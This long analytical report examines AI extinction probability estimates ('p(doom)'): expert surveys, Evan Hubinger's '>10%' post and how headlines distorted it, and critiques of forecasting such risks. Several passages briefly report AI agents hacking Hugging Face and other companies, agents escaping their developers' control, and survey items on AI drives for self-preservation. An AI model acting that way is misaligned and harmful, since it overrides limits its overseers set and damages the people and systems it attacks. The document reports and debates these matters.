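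The link between knowledge and opinion is weak. People who knew about instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation, were less likely to think the risks were overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, which when squared means that familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in opinion. The gap was bigger on whether we could always turn AI off. Only 15% of those who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) thought we could, against 41% of the others. Still, most of the others didn't think so either. Someone who assumes that a person with a low p(doom) is ignorant will often be wrong.

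Knowing the vocabulary may also be a badge. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the term "coherent extrapolated volition", one of the four safety concepts, and someone could have thought hard about AI risk without ever coming across it. In the survey, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, yet 51% agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, so many people evidently had the idea without knowing the term well.

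### Badge or belief

Experts' opinions would cluster like this if they sincerely disagreed about one basic question. Someone who thinks AI will never have goals of its own, for example, will fairly naturally conclude that people can switch it off and that the danger is exaggerated. But opinions would cluster in much the same way if people picked up the whole set from their colleagues. Both explanations can be true of the same person, because an opinion can mark someone as a member of a group and still be sincerely held.

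One way to separate them is to check whether opinions correlate even when neither implies the other. In party politics, views on gun laws help predict views on taxes, which is a sign of group loyalty. Field's survey included a statement of this kind, that some AIs may deserve moral concern for their own sake. Agreement with it had little correlation with the other beliefs, which counts against a purely tribal explanation. Many respondents also mixed the two sets of opinions. Since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both.

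The reading passages could have provided another test, because a good argument should change a sincere opinion more easily than one held as a badge. Opinions barely moved, which Field suggests reflects two robust worldviews. But only 87 people got past the passages, about 22 for each of the four, which is too few to detect a modest change. The safety researchers' agreement is also hard to interpret, because there were at most about ten of them and most came from the fellowship that supported the survey. They might agree because they had studied the same arguments, or because they knew each other.

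Some disagreements turn out to be about a specific question. *Munk AI debate*, a post by a researcher who disagrees with LeCun, attributes most of their difference to one technical question. LeCun thinks he knows in outline how to build human-level AI that stays subservient, and the researcher thinks LeCun's design would produce AI that callously pursues its own interests. A participant in the tournament of specialists and superforecasters found arguing over a well-defined p(doom) frustrating, but learned from it that the main disagreement was about whether AI would transform the world this century. Events could settle both disagreements, and neither looks like mere loyalty to a side.

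A direct test of the badge would be to show experts the same argument, telling some that it came from Yampolskiy and others that it came from Andreessen. If they judged it by its author's camp, that would be tribalism, whatever their p(doom). Field could also ask the same people about the nine statements again. In the original survey, 37% expected future AIs to be tools without goals or drives of their own. Axios reported in September 2026 that some AI agents had since acted autonomously and maliciously, which gives people who held that view as a forecast a reason to reconsider it.

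## An Anthropic researcher's "more than 10%", September 2026

Wikipedia lists Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of human extinction within ten years as over 10%. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is research on making AI systems act in line with human goals and values. He gave the estimate on X on the evening of 8 September 2026, in a reply to Jacob Coxon, who had just announced his resignation from the company.

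Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reproduces Hubinger's reply, which began "Jacob is correct here". Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and added that Anthropic was trying its best, but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one.

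X builds the time of posting into each post's ID number. By that clock, Coxon posted just after 5 p.m. in San Francisco and Hubinger replied 83 minutes later. It was already 9 September in London, so some reports date both posts to the Wednesday. Later that night Samuel Marks, who also works at Anthropic, joined in with a post that Newport (2026), in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, quotes. Readers could easily run the three posts together, but they make different claims:

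| Person | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI "could kill us all" | "by the end of the decade" | None given |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | "within the next decade" | Over 10% |
| Marks | Human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | "in the next few years" | None given |

*The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that Coxon's post drew 159 million views and Hubinger's 41 million. Hubinger had been posting similar warnings for years, but they had received much less attention. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, thinks the public had become more willing to listen since July, when OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) notes that the posts also came only days after Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders issued their own warnings. Hubinger's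 job probably helped too, because Coxon had left but Hubinger was still running the research meant to prevent such a disaster.

The BBC and CBS reported the figure the next day. CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), gives the number and the outcome but no time frame. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* included all three in its headline, and its subheading put the figure just below the New York Jets' chances of reaching the playoffs. The comparison gives American football fans a feel for the size of the number, but football forecasters have many past seasons to work from, and anyone can check their odds against the result within a few months.

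### What Hubinger left out

Hubinger named an outcome and a period, unlike many people in Wikipedia's table. But he gave only a lower limit, so his actual estimate could have been 11% or 90%.

He also didn't say what he assumed governments and AI companies would do. Suppose he thought the risk was 15% if development continued as it was and 3% if the world slowed it down, and considered the two equally likely. His overall estimate would then be 9%, so "more than 10%" would be true only if he assumed no slowdown.

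Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) carries part of the BBC's report, which noted that Hubinger hadn't spelled out how AI might wipe people out. He had called the risk from existing models "low", but worried that AI might soon develop and improve itself until it threatened humanity's existence. The lack of a plan for aligning such a system is a reason to fear it, but it doesn't explain why the chance should be above 10% rather than, say, 3%.

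Many headlines reported a more than 10% chance that AI "could" kill all humans, which literally means the chance that AI will be able to, whether or not it ever does. Hubinger's wording also allows that reading, but he almost certainly meant the chance that AI will actually do it, since people have had weapons that could kill enormous numbers for decades without using them that way, and he was agreeing with somebody who had just quit in alarm.

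### How a decade became "by 2030"

On 10 September a small site called Auton AI News published Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*. The headline combines Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's deadline and attributes both to Coxon. The summary directly below it correctly gives no percentage for Coxon and attributes the figure of more than 10% over a decade to Hubinger.

Amanda Shendruk (2026) made a similar slip on 16 September in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, published in the newsletter Not-Ship. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's sentence correctly, but a few lines later describes it as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". Five days later, The Irish Times published an opinion column, *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), whose full headline continues with the question of whether to invest in a pension. The line beneath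 the headline gives the odds of humans still existing by 2030 as "almost 90 per cent".

The confusion is understandable. "The end of the decade" is about 2030, while "within the next decade" normally means by September 2036. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) uses "within the next decade" in the text but "within the decade" in the subheading, which could mean either.

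The change makes the claim much stronger. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, or roughly 4% by the end of 2030. Reaching 10% by then would require a risk of about 2.4% a year. Hubinger may not think the risk is spread evenly, and he might accept the earlier date if he expects superintelligence very soon, but he didn't give that date himself.

Other alterations were smaller:

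- Maxwell's headline has "10%" where Hubinger wrote "more than", which turns a lower limit into an estimate. The summary adds "without proper safeguards", a condition that isn't in the quoted post.
- The headline of McGreevy (2026), *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, on Fox Business, is accurate. The page's title, which appears in browser tabs, has a "senior Anthropic official" who "admits" that the risk "is greater than 10 percent". People admit facts, so the wording turns one man's opinion into something the company knew.
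- 650 KENI's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026), from an Alaskan radio station, replaces the decade with "soon" and leaves the number out of the headline.
- Axios described the researchers as acknowledging a "non-zero chance", which would be equally true of one in a billion.
- By 17 September the summary of Brown (2026), *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, had no percentage at all and attributed the warning to people in the AI industry.

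Of these changes, "by 2030" and "admits" make the story more frightening, while "non-zero" and "without proper safeguards" make it milder. The mix looks more like carelessness and compression than a campaign to scare people.

### Does a percentage imply knowledge?

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), the programmer Jake Gold objects that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will assume it is an expert estimate, when nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and no field has a record of predicting one. Epidemiologists during the COVID pandemic, by contrast, could study infected populations, earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology. Gold adds that Hubinger graduated from college only in 2019 and that neither he nor Coxon has broad experience of biology, infrastructure or government.

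Gold's point about experience is the weaker part of the argument. If nobody has a record of predicting AI extinction, forty more years in computing wouldn't provide one. Geoffrey Hinton, whose career has been very long, called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable" the same week. But Hinton also supports Gold's main point. In August he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess" and giving their gut feeling, Axios reports.

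Gold accepts that programmers often attach probabilities to uncertain beliefs, and that this helps them compare and revise those beliefs. He objects to doing so in front of people who will mistake a belief for a measurement. Hubinger marked the number as his own opinion by writing "I personally think", but most headlines dropped the phrase. Gold offers no evidence of how readers took the figure. They may have been more sceptical than he fears, since Solnit (2026) found in *Yes They Want to Kill Us* that many people deeply distrust everyone in the AI industry.

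Shendruk goes further and calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", backed only by the speaker's reputation. Shendruk also argues that averaging doesn't help, because combining baseless numbers produces another baseless number. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Shendruk quotes, have argued this at greater length.

"A hunch with a percent sign" is a fair description of Hubinger's figure, because it isn't based on any measurement. But such hunches can still be used to compare people's views, as Shendruk's own article shows. In the 2022 tournament of specialists and superforecasters, the gloomiest group had a median estimate of 4.75% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. Hubinger gave more than twice that, for a period ending 64 years sooner. The tournament took place before most of the recent progress in AI, so the difference doesn't show that he is wrong, but it does show that he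 wasn't merely repeating what specialists had said then.

### Is it wrong to frighten people?

Bryan Cantrill, an engineer who builds computers, has a moral objection. In *The contagion of fear*, Cantrill (2026) confesses to a prank from his first year at university. He and some friends told a lab full of students writing term papers that a virus was spreading through the machines. People screamed, yanked out cables and lost work in the week before finals. When the friends explained it was a joke, some students didn't believe them.

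Cantrill concludes that experts hold the public's trust and must be careful with it, especially when they raise an alarm. Fear spreads more easily than the evidence that follows it. Once enough experts are frightened, their number starts to look like evidence, even if many of them became frightened because other experts were.

The comparison fails in one respect, because Cantrill knew there was no virus, while Hubinger seems to believe what he wrote. Someone who sincerely thought the building was on fire would be wrong to keep quiet, even if their evidence later turned out to be poor. So the charge of irresponsibility depends on whether 10% is a reasonable estimate, which the prank can't settle.

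Cantrill also argues that engineering takes more than intelligence, because someone has to act in the physical world, and robots can't yet do what the extinction scenarios require. He asks for evidence to match such an extraordinary claim, and complains that Coxon mentions attacks on infrastructure and "extinction-level bioweapons" without saying how they would work. Claiming a chance above 10% requires less evidence than making a flat prediction, but it still requires some, and neither man's post contained much.

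Cantrill also mistakenly credits the 10% to Coxon, with Hubinger agreeing, and describes it as the chance that AI "will" kill all humans. Hubinger's word was "could", which some headlines kept, but "will" is probably closer to what he meant.

### What exactly is the danger?

Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, takes the title from Marks's post and asks what could be similarly bad. Benthall starts from a formula that specialists in disasters use:

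risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The hazard is the probability of the dangerous event, the exposure is the value of what it threatens, and the vulnerability is how badly the event would damage it. For a flood, these are the chance of high water, the houses in its path and how easily they wash away. For extinction, the exposure is everyone alive and everyone who might have lived later. The hazard in Hubinger's post is just "AI", which Benthall considers far too vague.

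In many stories about extinction, an engineered virus or a nuclear war kills people, and AI only makes that easier or more likely. Benthall finds it odd that such stories cause alarm about AI and not about weak public health systems or nuclear weapons. Whether a virus could kill everyone is a question for biologists, not for people who test language models. If such a virus is possible, somebody might eventually design it without AI.

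A single percentage does hide this. A figure of 10% could combine a 20% chance that AI produces such a virus with a 50% chance that humanity fails to survive it, or an 80% chance of the virus with a 12.5% chance of failing to survive. In the first case it would be natural to concentrate on AI, but in the second the virus is so likely that most of the hope lies in vaccines and other defences.

Benthall's argument works best against scenarios in which people misuse AI. Hubinger was worried about self-improving systems that nobody knows how to align, where the AI itself is the hazard. Benthall recognises this when he discusses Hinton, who had told the BBC that anyone wondering what it is like not to be the most intelligent species should "go ask a chicken". Benthall replies that humanity's vulnerability to domination is a question for social scientists, who could study how AI systems would get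 energy and parts, and how people might sabotage them.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist, says the dangerous systems are a narrow class of AI agents. An agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and then carries it out. In the dangerous cases he describes, developers have given the agent hacking tools, removed the model's guardrails, put few or no limits on what the program may do, and left it running for days without supervision. He says Anthropic and OpenAI could stop working on these agents with almost no loss of projected revenue.

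That fits the summer's hacking incidents better than it fits Hubinger's post, since he had called the risk from existing models low. Newport came closer to the actual disagreement the next day in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), where he argues that neither company can build superintelligence and that doing so would take many more technical breakthroughs. If only superintelligence could kill everyone, the risk over ten years is the chance that it arrives in that time, multiplied by the chance that it kills everyone in that time if it does arrive.

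Newport disputes the first number, while Hubinger's remark about having no plan is about the second. Anyone who puts the first below 10% has to reject Hubinger's total of more than 10%, even if they think superintelligence would certainly kill us. Newport finds the extinction figure absurd but still wants both companies stopped, and calls a consumer boycott of them "a good start".

### What the defenders defended

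Several people supported Hubinger that fortnight, mostly by defending his worry rather than his number. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reports that AI researchers backed the warning while the Pentagon rejected it. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, compares the hacking incidents to cockroaches, because anyone who sees one should suspect many more. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic and Meta revealed that their own agents had also hacked other companies.

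These incidents are evidence for the worry, contrary to the complaint that it has none. Companies have lost control of agents they were testing, and didn't always notice at once. But nobody can work out from these incidents whether the chance of extinction is 1%, 10% or 40%, because many more things would have to happen between a hacked website and the death of everyone.

Liron Shapira's reason for asking guests on Doom Debates for a number is a better defence of Hubinger's. He argues that even a very rough figure separates people who take the danger seriously from people who don't. "More than 10%" shows that Hubinger meant more than that extinction is conceivable, which his first sentence alone would have left unclear. Forlini (2026) made a different complaint in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, that Coxon's warning didn't tell people what to do. Hubinger's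 didn't either, and a more precise percentage wouldn't have helped.

### Marketing before a stock market listing

When Hubinger posted, Anthropic was a $965 billion company preparing to go public. Benthall noted the timing, and Solnit reports that some people called the whole thing a PR stunt, on the theory that a product powerful enough to destroy the world must be impressive. Coxon had anticipated this and wrote that it was "not a marketing stunt", though the denial alone doesn't rule one out.

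The timing of a warning is evidence of marketing only if a sales motive made a warning at that time more likely. If someone warns often, a sales motive hardly changes that likelihood. If Hubinger had posted such a warning every three months for years, without considering the share price, one would have fallen in the three months before a listing, whatever the listing's date.

Hubinger's earlier statements are stronger evidence that he means it. In a 2022 talk reported by Newton, he guessed that an AI that thought it could kill us "just murders us". Claude didn't exist then and no listing was in sight, so he can't have invented the belief to sell shares in 2026. His 2026 statement would also be odd advertising, because investors don't usually want to hear that a company has no plan for the main danger of its product. The resignation that prompted the statement came with an accusation that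 Anthropic was gambling with people's lives.

None of this clears the company entirely. A sincere belief can also be convenient, and Anthropic might tolerate a frightening post from a senior employee more readily if it thought the attention would do no harm. An internal message approving or encouraging the post would be good evidence of that, but the post's date alone is not. Newton, who thinks people should take the warnings seriously, still calls AI companies "flawed messengers" and says critics can reasonably suspect them of marketing, shifting blame and shaping regulation in their own favour, among other things.

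### Distraction from present harms

Shendruk's second argument is that talk of extinction makes people worry less about what AI is already doing. She points to a database of more than 1,600 incidents, including a self-driving car that hit a child in California and a fraud that used fake videos of Canada's prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) makes the same argument about data centres and military AI, and adds that technology executives are getting very rich in the meantime. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) calls extinction a story the industry itself has imposed.

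The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi had already tested part of this. In 2025 they published three online survey experiments in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, with 10,800 participants in total and a plan registered in advance. They showed participants news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits, then measured how concerned they were about different dangers.

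The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, so one concern did not displace the other. Participants worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction.

That is strong evidence against the simplest version of the charge, but not against every version. Reading a few headlines in a survey is unlike living through two weeks of news coverage. Extinction could also still crowd out other subjects on front pages and in legislatures, where space and time are limited in a way that a person's worries aren't. And the experiments measured what people worry about, not how they understand a figure like "more than 10%".

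Politicians that week addressed both an attack that had already happened and a technology that nobody had yet built. Newton reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence before Coxon and Hubinger posted.

In *P(doom)*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) describes looking up the Wikipedia page because of the viral figure. Ronacher came away thinking that AI won't cause extinction, and wrote mostly about what it is doing to people and how much power two companies now have.

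## Narayanan and Kapoor's case that the numbers have no basis

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists whom Shendruk quotes, set out their argument in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. They ask readers to imagine them announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. Anyone would ask for their evidence. They think people are slower to ask when the subject is AI because most percentages come from some sensible method and we get used to trusting them.

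Their objection is narrower than Shendruk's. They object to governments using forecasts of extinction, but not to researchers making them as an academic exercise or companies using them for their own decisions. A government that limits people's freedom, they argue, owes those people a justification that reasonable people can't reject. A rule against releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, would cost some companies a great deal, and those companies could fairly demand a stronger justification than an expert's hunch.

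A forecaster who wants to convince a skeptic can count similar past events, derive the probability from a theory, or ask the skeptic to trust their judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for AI extinction.

### Counting past cases

An insurer prices a driver's policy by looking at accidents among similar drivers. Statisticians call such a group a reference class, and somebody has to choose whether it includes, for example, drivers in the same city or only those of the same age. The choice makes little difference for car accidents, perhaps 20%, but it makes more in politics. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, all of which have precedents.

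Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human extinction caused by AI has no close precedent. People have compared it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but these comparisons provide little evidence about whether anyone can build superintelligence or whether people could control it.

Scott Alexander thinks past cases at least provide a starting point. In his 2024 Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, he notes that most technologies don't destroy the world, so anyone's initial estimate for AI should be low. But AI is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts is, so the estimate has to rise from there. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't specify how far the estimate should rise. Someone who starts at one in a million could follow it and stop at either 0.1% or 20%.

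### Deriving the number from a theory

In one Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes says he has exactly a two in three chance of catching a suspect. He can be this precise because he has deduced that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel inside one of them, and the rest of the man's behaviour follows from that.

Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to estimate how often large ones occur. Using physics and data from nuclear tests, researchers can also estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming around the world. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI. Several researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain, but they had to guess how much computing the brain does. Even a correct estimate would only help predict when AGI will arrive, not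 whether it would kill anyone.

Joseph Carlsmith's chain of six probabilities comes closer to a theory of the danger, and it makes the reasoning easier to criticise because someone who disagrees can point to the step they reject. But the product is only as reliable as the six probabilities, and Carlsmith estimated them all by judgment.

### What the 2022 tournament found

Narayanan and Kapoor describe such judgments as "feelings dressed up as numbers", and their main evidence is the tournament of specialists and superforecasters. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, and they consider it the best exercise of its kind. They took the AI figures below from its results, and the other figures come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*:

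| Median estimate, by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI experts only) | 0.38% |

Individual forecasts differed more than the medians did. The middle half of the AI experts gave figures from 0.25% to 12%. A quarter of the superforecasters gave figures that look like zero on the chart. So after months of trying to persuade each other, an AI expert near the top of the first group and a superforecaster near the bottom of the second were still at least a hundredfold apart.

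This was a disappointment because, as Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill should have led everyone towards good estimates. Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, since a forecast for 2100 was unlikely to embarrass them. The strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were. Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give them for nuclear war and biological threats. General pessimism could produce that pattern, but so could a belief that AI will make the other two more dangerous.

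Narayanan and Kapoor also read the participants' written reasons. Some imagined that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster, and accidentally wipe us out. Others were less worried because AI might look for resources in space. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they think anyone can do it, and they found no sign that it drew on special knowledge.

Some participants may still have been right. If the true chance is about 3%, the typical AI expert was right and failed to convince the others. But an outsider can't tell from the tournament which group to believe.

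### What the survey of AI authors found

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger survey from 2023, with answers from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those contacted. Among the 655 who answered the question about extinction in the next 100 years, the mean estimate was 14.4% but the median was 5%, because a minority gave very high estimates.

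Other respondents saw different wordings, chosen at random, and their answers give reason to doubt the averages. Some were asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by "future AI advances", and others only about cases where humans are unable to control future AI systems. Losing control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. But the second question had a mean answer of 19.4% and a median of 10%, compared with 16.2% and 5% for the first. Chance alone would produce a gap that large between the means less than 1% of the time.

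The survey's forecasts of dates were just as unstable. Some people had to name the year by which machines had a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others had to give the probability of this happening by fixed years, and their combined answers put the 50% point 34 years away.

Grace and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They describe their respondents as experts in AI with no unusual skill at forecasting, and cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. Seeing examples of very unlikely events made people's estimates much lower. Shendruk quotes part of the warning but leaves out that Grace and colleagues still think AI researchers are among the best placed to make educated guesses, as one source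 of evidence alongside hardware trends, economics and the views of skilled forecasters.

Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore such surveys. They suspect the figures are too high, partly because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They suspect a similar bias among forecasters, whose community overlaps with effective altruism. But in the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage of the report quoted by a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. The worry about selection therefore applies much more to the experts.

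They also argue that the usual scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives an event a probability of zero gets an infinite penalty if it happens, so someone who is unsure would do better to give a higher estimate. But a higher estimate isn't always a mistake. Suppose someone thinks the true chance of an event is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. Their estimate should be the average of the three, about 3.4%, even though the middle value is 0.1%. If they are right about their uncertainty, about 3.4% of such events will happen.

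### How many forecasts it would take

A forecaster who can't explain a number might still earn trust through a good record, but building a record takes a long time when the events are rare.

Suppose two forecasters estimate the chances of the same unlikely, unrelated events. One always says 1%, the other always says 0.1%, and one of them is right. If none of the first 299 events happens, the 1% forecaster looks wrong, because there would be less than a 5% chance of that result if the true probability were 1%. But even if the 0.1% forecaster is right, there is a 26% chance that at least one of the 299 events will happen, which would leave the matter unclear.

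A judge would need about 630 questions to have no more than a 5% chance of backing the wrong forecaster, whichever one is right. The 1% forecaster expects about six of the 630 events to happen, and the other expects fewer than one, so the judge could side with the first if three or more happen and with the second otherwise. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, and 38 of them had known answers by the time of the first review. At 38 answers per tournament, it would take about 17 tournaments to get 630, even if every question were about a rare event.

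Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that far more forecasts would be needed. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a forecast below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the two forecasters differ on only about one question in a hundred. They calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, or a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better. They conclude that nobody could ever detect a habit of overestimating rare events.

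That conclusion is too strong. In their example the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on ordinary events hides the difference between them. If both answered the same questions, their scores on the ordinary ones would be identical and cancel out. The logarithmic rule would then need something like a hundred thousand questions to tell them apart, or about a thousand if the judge kept only those on which they disagreed. Researchers could collect a thousand questions, though that is a lot, and the replayed cities in *ForecastBench-Sim* show one way to do it.

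They would then have to show that someone who is good at predicting rare events in a simulated city, or rare floods and bankruptcies, is also good at predicting human extinction. So the problem with track records is mostly the reference class problem again, because the size of the sample matters less than whether it is relevant to AI extinction.

### Whether short-range skill carries over

The tournament's organisers had hoped that people's accuracy on short-range questions would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions with known answers. Accuracy on those questions had a correlation close to zero with estimates of each of the long-term risks, so the most accurate forecasters were roughly as pessimistic about 2100 as the least accurate.

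Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who insists on using the estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because skilled forecasters usually do better than specialists. The results on these questions weaken that recommendation. Experts answering within their own fields did about as well overall as the superforecasters, and on AI they did better. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%.

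People who underestimate how fast AI will improve may also underestimate the danger, if the danger comes from very capable systems. But four benchmarks are a small sample, and someone could predict the gold medal correctly and still be wrong about extinction.

The typical participant also did worse than a simple rule that always predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Such a rule is no use for judging p(doom), because it would predict every year that humanity survives and would be right every time until a catastrophe happened.

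The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, which counts against Shendruk's dismissal of averages, at least on short-range questions. But averaging removes errors only when they point in different directions, and Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned that people forecasting AI extinction may share the same biases.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about forecasting AI milestones, such as benchmark scores and economic effects, because people can check the answers. The evidence on how well such forecasts do is mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a set of forecasts for 2025. The median forecast was about right on two benchmarks, fairly close on two more, and 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skills. The tournament's forecasts, which looked further ahead, did much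 worse.

Tetlock helped to run the tournament. A few months before it began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are a poor fit for existential risk because feedback is slow and good short-term stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

### Alexander's defence

Alexander is responding to people who think it makes no sense to give a probability for a one-off event. He compares a fair coin, which has a 50% chance of landing heads, with a coin you suspect is biased, though you don't know which way. You would still give heads a 50% chance, although you know much less about the second coin. He argues that a probability describes the balance between the possible outcomes, and that someone who wants to know how much evidence is behind it can ask.

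Alexander also points to Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. If they put the chance of a president's impeachment at 17%, he says, that number is useful because things they call 17% likely happen about 17% of the time, other good forecasters would arrive at something similar, and an oil trader who used it would make more money than one who picked a number at random. He says anyone who still refuses to call it a probability can call it a "shmrobability" and treat it exactly the same way. His own shmrobability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 is 20%.

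The argument works well for impeachments, but the 20% lacks what made the 17% useful. Nobody has a track record of predicting events like AI extinction, and good forecasters who discussed it for months still gave very different estimates. Alexander accepts that people should hold such numbers more lightly than forecasts about politics, but thinks a probability is still the clearest way to express a lightly held opinion. That is a good reason for Yoshua Bengio to say 20% when asked for his opinion, but a much weaker reason for a government to act on that number.

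Alexander's most disputed claim is that somebody who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. The podcast Increments devoted an episode, *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, to answering him, and its hosts call the claim insane. One problem is that the answer depends on how you divide up the possibilities. If you also knew nothing about whether a plague or a nuclear war would be what destroys the world, you would have to give each of the three 50%, for a total of 150%. Little else in Alexander's defence depends on this claim, since he thinks everyone knows quite a lot about whether technologies destroy the world.

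Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander that unique events can have probabilities. They object that these particular estimates are unreliable and that governments shouldn't rely on them. Better evidence could make the estimates more reliable. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore disappears, because Alexander is explaining what a p(doom) means rather than whether governments should act on it.

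### The argument from the spread

Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *Not Even Wrong* goes further. It compares AI researchers to a roomful of cardiologists who look at the same scans and put a patient's chance of heart failure anywhere from 0.1% to 99%. Nobody would treat that as reasonable disagreement about a hard case. The essay contrasts p(doom) with a figure calculated in 1662 by the London merchant John Graunt, who found that about 36 in every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Anyone could have used the parish records to correct a mistake in his figure.

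The full range from 0% to 99% makes the comparison look stronger than it is. The zero comes from Marc Andreessen, an investor. AI experts in the tournament mostly gave estimates between 0.25% and 12%. That range is still far too wide for a heart clinic, but it doesn't imply that any number is as good as any other. Cardiologists can also learn from the outcomes of earlier patients, so if they disagree that much, some of them must be ignoring the evidence, whereas AI researchers could disagree because they have so little evidence.

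Narayanan and Kapoor claim that no outcome could settle whether 95% or 50% is right. That is true if neither figure has a date. But if both are estimates of extinction by 2040 and humanity survives past that date, the evidence will favour 50% over 95% by ten to one. Survival counts against very high estimates, though it hardly distinguishes between low ones.

The essay has a better reply to Alexander's shmrobability. If p(doom) is a rough way of talking, people should stop multiplying it by the value of the future to decide where to spend money. A serious input to policy should meet the standards for such inputs, and Alexander's defense of p(doom) as a rough way of talking doesn't show that it does.

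### Challenger

But people sometimes have to decide before good evidence exists. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) illustrates this with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On the night before the launch in January 1986, engineers who had worked on the booster rockets warned that the cold could make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials were appalled at the idea of a delay, the engineers' own managers overruled them, and seven people died.

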